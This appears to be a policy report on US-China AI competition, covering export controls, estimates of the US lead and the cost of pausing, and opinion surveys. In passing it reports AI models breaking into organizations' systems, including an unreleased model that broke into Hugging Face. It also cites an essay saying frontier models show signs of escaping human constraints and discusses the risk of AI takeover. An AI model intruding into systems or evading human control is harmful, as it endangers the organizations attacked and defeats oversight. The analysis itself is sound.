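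In the best-known result of the talks, Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed in Peru in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, admits that hardly any reasonable person would disagree, yet the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so China had to differ publicly from Russia to agree. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva earlier in 2024 to discuss AI risks, without significant results.

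The statement includes no way to check that either side complies. Still, American chip controls were in force throughout the negotiations and did not stop China from agreeing. This is modest evidence that a country can restrict a rival's access to technology while negotiating with it.

Sullivan wants Trump and Xi to build on the statement, though he expects AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily work out everything an algorithm can do. The same model may help both scientists and armies, and in the United States competing companies build AI rather than the government. He also told PBS that the world will need a new AI safety institution that includes governments, companies and civil society.

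### Keep the lead first

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress in January 2026 that selling advanced AI chips to China was like selling it the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet (Pottinger, 2026, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*). He asked Congress to reverse the H200 decision and close the loopholes that let Chinese companies make, buy or rent computing power. He also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their rules on chipmaking machines.

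Pottinger spent much of his testimony replying to people who think the controls can't work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". Pottinger quoted Chinese engineers who were far more pessimistic about China's prospects. Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, thought there was at most a 20 percent chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years, because China had too little computing power. Others in Washington hoped that China would become "addicted" to American chips and stop trying to make its own. In response, Pottinger quoted a Chinese industry leader who had said that importing Nvidia's chips would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently.

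Pottinger's subject was chip sales, and he did not discuss slowing AI down or losing control of it. That omission doesn't show that he opposes a slowdown. Someone could accept all his recommendations and also want American companies to slow down, as Amodei does.

David Feith, a former senior director for technology on the National Security Council staff, made a similar case to a Senate committee in June. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He also described large gaps in the chip limits. He cited another estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, and said Chinese companies could also rent American chips in foreign data centers without moving them across a border. He supported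 bills to write the limits into law, extend them to rented computing power and require chipmakers to build in ways to detect smuggling.

Feith takes the smuggling and China's complaints as signs of "a policy that is biting". Sullivan similarly asks why China would want the controls lifted if they didn't work. They are right up to a point, since companies rarely smuggle what they can easily make or buy at home. But this shows only that the controls hinder China, not that they hinder it enough to preserve an American lead. If a third of China's computing power really was smuggled, the controls have large gaps.

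Critics also worry that the controls encourage China to become self-sufficient. Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable controls. That weakens the claim that China wants its own chips because of the controls, but the controls could still make it try harder. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, thinks they slow Chinese AI companies now but also give China's chip industry a stronger reason to build a complete supply chain at home, as he explains in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026).

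Controls on chips don't stop Chinese companies from copying models trained on American chips. Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council before joining Anthropic, told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to stay "right on our heels" despite having less computing power. Protecting a model's weights would not stop this either, because distillation needs only the model's outputs.

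The future of the controls is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes two options, making deals with China over technology or enforcing the controls firmly, but considers a middle course more likely than either.

### Ban superintelligence, or question the race

Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2007 to 2011, and Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama, signed the October 2025 statement that called for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Their signatures show that people can spend years working on threats from hostile states and still support a ban. But the statement is very short and doesn't explain how to enforce a ban or persuade China to join one, which are the questions where their experience would be most useful.

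Beall (2025), a former director of AI policy at the Defense Department, told Congress that the United States was in two races with China. One is for commercial, military and political advantage, and great powers have competed like that before. The other, toward superintelligence, has no precedent. This distinction helps explain how former officials could want to win the first race and also want nobody to build superintelligence. But because companies use the models they sell to build better ones, pushing ahead in one race may also speed up the other.

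R. David Edelman, who was Obama's chief cyber diplomat, doubts that a race with China drives American policy. He told Brookings that the idea of a race is deeply built into Chinese politics and economics, but that in the United States it is more "a rationalization of policy". He said American politicians find it easier to act when they have a competitor. Ryan Hass, who worked on China at Obama's National Security Council and hosted the discussion, asked whether people were using the idea to advance other goals. Edelman thought people in both countries were, and Americans more so.

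Edelman still wants the United States to stay at the frontier and expects it to. But he thinks power comes mainly from using AI throughout the economy, so it matters less who builds the best model first. If he is right, a few months' delay at the frontier would hurt the United States less than people like Pottinger fear, as long as American businesses kept adopting the models they already had.

Edelman worries most about an accident that escalates between the United States and China. For example, an air defense system that uses AI might shoot down a plane without anyone being able to explain why. Leaders might have very little time to talk before their armed forces responded. He told Brookings that the two governments need the kind of hard conversations that Americans and Soviets held for decades. He also recalled Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's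 warning of an American missile attack was false.

Petrov's case exposes a gap in the 2024 nuclear statement. Biden and Xi agreed that a human should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a human who trusts an AI system's warning too much could still start a war by mistake. An agreement that also covered warning systems would do more for safety, though it would presumably take even longer to negotiate.

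### What serving officials say

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has helped lead the Trump administration's talks with China about AI. In early September 2026 he argued that the United States had to win, saying that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Later that month he said that AI companies "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He was explaining why the government would not shield them from liability, not asking the whole industry to slow down.

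When a journalist later asked him about executives who fear losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He said the administration aimed for "safe acceleration" and reserved the right to intervene if a company pressed ahead despite safety concerns.

Bessent's statements are consistent only if he expects few companies to take his advice to slow down. He thinks it would be disastrous if China caught up, which could happen if all the leading American companies slowed down, but no company has much reason to slow down alone. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more direct and ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

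However, Bessent sounds much like Sullivan on talks with Beijing. Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi had already agreed in September to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Chip controls were not part of the discussion when Bessent proposed the alerts (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving them out probably made agreement easier, but it meant the deal did not address the main dispute between the countries.

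### Where they agree and where they part

Officials from both parties want to protect American models from theft and copying, and both the Biden and Trump administrations have wanted to test powerful models before release. Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons is even less controversial. The United States can do much of this without knowing whether China will do the same, but the downsides of slowing AI development depend largely on what China does.

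The pessimists think China would cheat on an AI agreement. NIPP (2026), a defense policy think tank, argues that Americans would mostly obey one because their courts enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It compares this to Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. It adds that China, being behind, would gain from slowing everyone else down while trying to speed up. This is a good argument against an agreement that relies on trust. It is weaker against an agreement with inspections, but Sullivan, who wants agreements, thinks inspecting AI would be very hard.

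China's public statements don't settle the question. Its commerce ministry attacked Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown, but Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, pointed out that Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. The ministry would probably have objected to that request whatever it thought of a slowdown. Chinese experts whom Qi quoted in Global Times, a state newspaper, saw little difference between Americans who want a slowdown and those who don't, because they believed both hope to contain China. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, was more conciliatory. At a meeting in Paris in February 2025, she regretted that worsening relations between China and the United States were making it harder to manage AI's risks together. Offering equal limits for both countries would be a better test of China's intentions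 than its reaction to Amodei's proposal.

Bessent has given two explanations for China's interest in talks. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May he said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. In October, as Brown reported, he said that Chinese officials hadn't realized how powerful their own open models were. He thought that an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped change their minds. If China wants talks because the United States is ahead, Pottinger's policy also helps diplomacy. If China is afraid of the technology itself, there is more room for an agreement that protects both countries, and sharing evidence of dangerous behavior might do more good than getting further ahead.

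The former officials also disagree about whether loss of control is close enough to shape policy now. In mid-2025 Sullivan thought existential questions were "just too imponderable at the moment". He took them seriously but felt less equipped to answer them, and he thought dealing with nearer risks would prepare governments for the larger ones. By January 2026 he was listing a misaligned system that threatened humanity among the reasons for talks with China, though he still saw it as a more distant risk. Mullen and Rice, by contrast, supported a ban on superintelligence before anyone had built it.

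Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February that critics of chip sales, including former Biden officials, were assuming superintelligence was near, and that progress had actually leveled off. That plateau is hard to believe in, because models broke into real organizations' systems that summer. The critics also had concerns that don't depend on superintelligence, such as cyberattacks and military planning.

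To plan for several possible futures at once, Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who worked on AI in the Biden administration, described eight scenarios in *Foreign Affairs*. In one, superintelligence is close, both countries are racing toward it and the loser cannot easily catch up. Sullivan told PBS that this scenario makes both investment in computing power and talks with China about safety more urgent. In another, competitors quickly copy each advance, so a lead is worth less and a company gains less from spending enormous sums to get there first. A short pause would also be less of a setback in that scenario, though Sullivan didn't draw that conclusion.

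### How far to trust the testimony

Former officials have seen information that the public hasn't. Sullivan told PBS that his staff had been sending him memos about DeepSeek for well over a year before the company surprised the world in early 2025. If so, the government knew more about Chinese AI than most outsiders did, but nobody can check this without seeing the memos. Secret intelligence is most useful for judging what China is doing. It helps much less in predicting whether a future American model will obey its developers, because the best evidence on that comes from experiments at the companies.

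Secret knowledge also goes out of date, especially about AI. Mullen retired more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared. Even recent officials may have had little experience with the technology. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he now uses AI tools avidly but used them much less as national security adviser, partly because the government was slow to adopt them. He and Rice both had access to secrets in that job, but only she has endorsed a ban, so such access evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion.

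Former officials who have spent their careers dealing with hostile governments are good at asking how an opponent would exploit an agreement, and enthusiasts for a pause should listen to them. But the same habits may lead them to overlook a danger that doesn't come from an opponent. Sullivan frankly described himself as a linear, concrete thinker who has trouble with ideas such as AI that keeps improving itself. His testimony is therefore more useful on chip sales and diplomacy than on loss of control.

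Some former officials now work for companies with a stake in the competition with China. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board a few months later. Chhabra was working for Anthropic when he warned the Senate that Chinese companies were copying American models, a practice that costs Anthropic money. He may well be right, and other officials have made the same complaint, but listeners should know who employs him. Companies' financial interests also differ. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while American AI companies gain if their Chinese competitors can't get them.

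The companies have also helped decide what Washington talks about. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Officials who already worried about China did not need companies to persuade them. But companies that want government support and little regulation have more reason to promote officials who talk about a race than those who would slow it down.

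Committees also choose their witnesses. Feith testified at a hearing with "American Dominance" in its title, so a witness who doubted that dominance was a sensible goal would have had to dispute the hearing's premise. Former officials who think the race is a mistake may also keep quiet because they hope to return to government. The number of public supporters for each position is therefore a poor measure of expert opinion.

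Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs in public, but were much blunter on background. They basically told the reporters that nothing mattered except keeping China from winning. This is the reporters' summary, not a transcript, but if it is accurate, it suggests that many in the administration would have put competition ahead of guardrails when the two conflicted.

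Agreement among witnesses is weaker evidence if they all rely on the same analysis. Pottinger and Feith both told Congress that America's best AI chips could soon be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's, and both took the figure from the same analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, himself a former official. Bipartisan support for export controls is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Sullivan and Pottinger are partly defending their own records. Sullivan built on restrictions that Trump's first administration had begun while Pottinger was in the White House.

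Former officials rarely make forecasts precise enough to check, so it is hard to judge how well they predict. Three days before leaving office, Sullivan told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe, a claim that almost no event could prove wrong. He did expect Trump to keep the chip controls, and he admitted to The Wire China that the decision to loosen them surprised him. He was wrong about his own government, which should be easier to predict than China's.

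Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, made a riskier prediction in March 2025, when he told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in an interview that extraordinarily capable AI would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. So far he looks right. Pottinger warned in January 2026 that H200 sales would strengthen China's armed forces, but Feith reported that China had received none of the chips by April, so the warning was still untested then. The predicted gap between American and Chinese chips will be easier to check. Pottinger said it would reach a factor of 17 by 2027, while Feith said only that it could.

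## Estimates of what slowing down would cost the US lead over China

Former officials rarely say how large the US lead over China is. Jake Sullivan did in October 2026, when he told a Harvard audience that the United States was about six months ahead in frontier AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He also warned against sacrificing safety to stay ahead. His estimate refers to the capability of the best models. The United States has a much larger lead in computing power, but that lead is harder to convert into time. Whether a slowdown looks acceptable depends largely on which of the two leads matters more.

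### Months of capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier has been American.

The measured US lead over China depends heavily on the test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23, 2026, scored 162 on Epoch's index. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) pointed out that an American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, first beat that score on April 23, six months earlier. The gap was about four months in hacking, where UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used three new cyber ranges with stronger defenses to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with a model from June. EconoTimes'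 *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) used a different index and reported a gap of 93 days.

Experts who give a single estimate tend to give a longer one. In July, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated the US lead at six to eight months in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In November, the writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

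Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by an analyst who writes as scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the gap despite this. Counting from the first American model with a higher score understates the gap, because American developers passed the Chinese model's level some time before that release, while counting from the last American model with a lower score overstates it. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines.

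Scores are also hard to convert into months. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about seven months of progress at that rate. But when Epoch AI measured the lag by date, it was only four months. Both figures could be right if progress has sped up, since 8 points in four months is 24 points a year. A month's delay would then mean a larger loss of capability than it used to.

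A gap in scores alone is a very poor measure of a lead in time. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. If both models are close to the maximum score on a test, a small difference can represent many months of work.

Release dates can also give a misleading measure of the lead. If an American company delays the release of a finished model by a month so that the government can examine it, the measured lead shrinks by a month even though the company has lost no capability.

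### Computing power

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research organization Forethought, puts the American lead in AI computing power at about 9 to 1. Wang's figure is roughly 7 to 1, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave about 10 to 1. Analysts generally calculate such ratios by estimating how many AI chips each country has and adjusting for how powerful they are. Smuggled chips are an obvious source of error.

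The gap is even wider in new production. CFR assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it called very aggressive assumptions. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027. China has more computing power than this suggests because it also uses American chips, so the size of the US lead depends on American export policy.

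AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why having nine times China's computing power does not put the United States years ahead. The chips are divided among many companies and uses, while progress depends on how much computing power a single project has. By its estimates, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In the group's scenario, China gathers 10 percent of the world total into one national project, which would put it level with OpenAI.

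CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise argues that national chip totals aren't what matters, and that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which then used about 100,000. But it expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which China would find much harder to gather.

### Forethought's case that pacing is affordable

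Parrack assumes that pacing would be good for safety and asks whether the United States could do it without losing too much of its lead over China. In the kind of pacing Parrack considers, companies would do less research on better AI, for example because of a cap on computing power, but would keep selling the AI they have.

The calculation compares individual companies. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Research speeds up less than proportionally, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. That is close to the square root of 3.5 (1.87). If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, a company needs four times as many chips to go twice as fast, and it loses relatively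 little speed by giving up some of its chips.

On this reasoning, a slowdown shrinks the lead only if American research becomes slower than Chinese research. If both companies devote the same share of their chips to research, the American company could match the Chinese company's pace with 29 percent of the computing power it now uses for research, and use the rest for safety and security. If it kept 57 percent, it would still have twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese company and work about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would keep growing.

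The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much lead a specific proposal would lose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) suggests that AI companies spend no more than 15 percent of their computing power on making AI more capable, with independent auditors checking the figures. In the paper's example, a company starts at 64 percent. If an American company cut that to 15 percent while a Chinese company with 3.5 times less computing power stayed at 64 percent, the American company would have about 0.8 times as much computing power for research as the Chinese company. It would work at about 91 percent of the Chinese company's speed and lose roughly one month of lead a year.

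Larsen and Dean estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period when AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. That is much longer than the month of lead the US would lose, but they think it would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Parrack also argues that a slower pace may not delay progress overall, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The argument is plausible, but nobody knows how many of those setbacks a slower schedule would have prevented.

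Computing power also determines how much AI a country can use. Even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, including several defenders for every AI attacker. If the United States had nine units of computing power to China's one, and each country used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each used half a unit for research, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

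The measured gap hasn't grown as these figures imply it should, which is their weak point. If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, they would do almost 23 months' worth of Chinese research every year, so their lead would grow by nearly 11 months a year. Epoch has found an average gap of seven months since 2023, and UK AISI has seen open models get closer on hacking. Timing may explain part of this. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research, which has only recently begun. The rest is probably because following is easier than leading.

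tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage or training on American models' outputs. They think the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. If Chinese companies keep up mainly by borrowing, they would slow down too, and pacing might cost even less than Parrack thinks. But if they keep up by getting more out of fewer chips, the American advantage in computing power is worth less than Parrack's estimate suggests and pacing would cost more.

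### What a 60- to 90-day wait would cost

Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the United States were six months ahead, and its research stopped completely during the wait while Chinese research continued, a 60-day wait would reduce the lead to four months and a 90-day wait would reduce it to three. If the lead were four months, the gap that UK AISI measured on hacking, a 90-day wait would reduce it to one month.

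But under the proposal, staff could keep doing research with the previous model. Suppose work that takes two months with the new model takes three with the old one. A 90-day wait would then delay progress by one month, and a 60-day wait by 20 days. If companies waited 90 days twice a year and China kept its normal speed, a six-month lead would last three years.

A wait would shorten the US lead more as AI does more of the research. If the new model made research three times as fast, a 90-day wait would shorten the lead by two months. The loss would therefore be largest when models were improving one another fastest, which is also when supporters of a wait most want one.

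The table starts from a six-month lead and measures progress in months of normal research. The speeds are invented, except in the fourth row, which uses the square root rule.

| During a 90-day wait | US progress | Chinese progress | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| American research stops | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| American research continues with the older model | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Same, but American companies block copying that provided half of China's progress | 2 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
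| Research with the older model, and China has doubled its computing power | 2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Research with the older model, and China steals the new model on the first day | 2 | – | 0 or less |

Many precautions are far less burdensome than a wait. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that a company might spend $25 million testing a model that cost at least $25 billion to train, or about a thousandth as much. People at AI companies said that most of the burden would come from complexity and personnel. Opposing safety tests because of China therefore requires a different argument from opposing a 90-day wait.

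### Theft, copying and chips

If China stole the leading US models, it would erase the US lead at once, however long that lead was. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, reports that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts, and argues that a state's hackers could easily steal the companies' secrets. The break-in doesn't show that hackers could copy the model weights, which are very large files. The risk of theft is also at least as great if the US doesn't slow down, because its companies then have less time to improve their security. Theft is therefore a reason not to slow down only if companies don't use the extra time to protect their models.

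A developer gains less by copying a model through its outputs. McGuire says this takes hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and replaces only part of the training process. He notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 often identified itself as Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder took K3's weak hacking results as further support for the accusation that Moonshot had copied American models, possibly because those models refuse many hacking requests, which would leave less to copy.

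*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that pacing would also slow China, because American companies would have less capable models to copy or steal. This effect would probably be small in a 90-day wait, since a Chinese company that is six months behind still has plenty to learn from the American models already on sale. It should be larger in a slowdown of a year or longer. One potential loophole is that if a company sold its new model during the wait, Chinese developers could use it in their own research before the company was allowed to.

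Chip smuggling makes the ratio of US to Chinese computing power uncertain. McGuire says the White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Feith cited an estimate that about a third of China's computing power was smuggled. If Parrack's 9-to-1 figure already counts those chips, removing them would raise the ratio to 13.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, adding them would lower it to 6 to 1.

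Looser export rules could help China more than smuggling does. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) examined a chip with half the performance of Nvidia's flagship at half the price, so twice as many would provide the same computing power for about the same money. IFP estimated that Chinese companies could also build training clusters as capable as American ones, at a 50 percent higher cost, with the older generation of chips that includes the H200, which Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell. It also thought such exports would do little to slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

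If exports doubled every Chinese company's computing power, the leading American company's advantage would fall from 3.5 to 1.75 times, and its research would be only about 1.3 times as fast. If a Chinese company's computing power grew 3.5-fold, the advantage would disappear. China could also eliminate it without importing chips if it pooled enough of those it has in one project. Parrack considers both pooling and failed export controls as objections. Both are serious because, in this analysis, pacing gives up little of the US lead only while American companies have far more chips than their rivals. Anthropic has a similar worry about 2028, when it expects Chinese companies to catch up if the United States doesn't close loopholes in its controls.

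### Would China keep racing?

Most of these calculations assume that China wouldn't choose to slow down. The Chinese government responded with hostility when Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace in September 2026. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". But Guo and the commerce ministry were responding to an essay that also called a Chinese lead a grave danger, so their hostility is weak evidence of how China views a slowdown itself. China also had no American offer to accept or refuse. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and rejected a slowdown himself.

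Two months later, in November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay that described frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints and warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay suggests that some people in the Chinese establishment take loss of control seriously. It doesn't oblige any Chinese company to wait, but it weakens the claim that Beijing would see every proposal for limits as an American trick.

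By mid-September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi agreed that month to incident alerts, and Bessent expected the two governments to exchange testing practices in November. Neither measure would require anybody to slow down, so an American official shouldn't count on them to reduce how much of its lead the US would lose by waiting. They could help indirectly, because if an AI system in one country caused a serious accident, the other government would hear about it sooner and might become more cautious with its own systems.

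China may also be less focused on the frontier than the word "race" implies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that the government's priorities and constraints on the industry have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. If so, China might not respond to an American slowdown by rushing toward superintelligence, though Chinese companies would presumably keep catching up.

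### Secret programs and the value of a lead

Measurements of the gap cover only models that outsiders can test. China could have a secret project with a much better model. A large project would need a lot of chips, so estimates of China's computing power put a rough limit on what such a project could achieve, but smuggling and rented chips abroad make that limit uncertain. But American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, which for a time included the one that broke into Hugging Face, so the true American lead may be longer than the published one.

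Even if the US lead could be measured perfectly, its value could still be uncertain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance. Factories, energy, alliances and engineers matter too. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

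The value of a month's lead also depends on which of Sullivan and Feldman's scenarios comes true. Giving up a month could be a serious loss if superintelligence is close. If competitors quickly copy each advance, a month's lead brings some sales and a temporary advantage in hacking.

A lead can give defenders time to prepare. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as advance notice of when anyone will be able to download a model with a dangerous ability and no safeguards. If a delay cut a four-month gap to three, hospitals and utilities would lose a month of that notice, although developers could make up for it by giving defenders earlier access to new models.

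## Survey experiments and war games

The way officials describe the tradeoff between AI safety and the US lead over China may affect how much of that lead Americans would give up. Survey experiments can test this by randomly assigning the wording each person sees, so a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the wording. War games have people act out the decisions of governments and companies, but usually without a comparison group.

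### Messages about an arms race

In January 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, published an experiment with about 2,000 Americans. They told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter of the sample then went straight to the questions. The rest read one of three short news articles:

- A senior National Security Council official wanted heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
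- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and urged people to use AI for the good of everyone.

Respondents then rated two statements. One supported more investment in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other supported working hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

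In the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. That figure is apparently the proportional fall in the level of agreement, not the share of people who changed their minds. The official's call to stay ahead of China had little effect on support for either investment or cooperation.

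The Musk result may be partly due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe used three articles and two statements, which gave them six tests. If the tests were independent and used the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26 percent. Hawking's article also warned of war but had little effect, so it is unclear why Musk's had one.

Zhang and Dafoe also didn't test what happens when officials first present AI as a security problem, because even the respondents who were given no article had just read about an arms race. They found that many Americans saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Respondents' views on military investment were almost uncorrelated with their views on cooperation (a correlation of −0.05). Of five possible areas for cooperation with China, respondents thought cooperation was most likely on keeping AI aligned with human values,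 with an average estimate of 48 percent.

### Newer surveys on security, safety and jobs

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters that allows a rough comparison of security and safety wording. In the poll, 71 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13 percent opposed it, while 59 percent supported federal national-security testing of the most capable models and 23 percent opposed it.

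| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory pre-release safety testing | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| National-security testing | 59% | 56% | 65% |

The security version had 16 points less support among Democrats and seven points less among Republicans, so it didn't win over conservatives who would otherwise have opposed testing. If each question went to half the sample, the margin of error on the overall 12-point difference would be about 8 points. The Republican difference could easily be chance. Only one of the two proposals mentions a mandatory test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "security". It is still a reason to doubt that Americans support testing mainly for national security.

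Mentioning a foreign threat seems to shift opinion more when the question is about weapons. Gallup found that 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first. However, a rival that already has a weapon is a stronger reason to build one than a rival that might get it.

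The evidence that security wording builds support for military AI is stronger than the evidence that it builds support for safety rules. None of these surveys randomly assigned people to hear the same rule justified by security, safety or economic benefits, an experiment that would settle the question.

Public support for American leadership in AI looks very different when a poll mentions a trade-off. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37 percent of 2,000 Americans gave the importance of US leadership the maximum score of ten, and 72 percent gave it at least six. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House about the race, but it had not asked what people would give up to lead. In an April 2026 poll reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred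 stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. They were also more likely than Democrats to think it important for the United States to be the leader in AI, by 54 percent to 34 percent, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

Military uses of AI can also make people want more international cooperation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, in which people chose between packages of AI rules. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation whether the rules covered workplaces, policing or the military. They also preferred international to national rules, modestly for workplaces and policing but more strongly for military AI. Perhaps people think of weapons as something countries have always had to negotiate about.

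In a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) unexpectedly found that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. This is only a correlation. One possible explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own army to have it.

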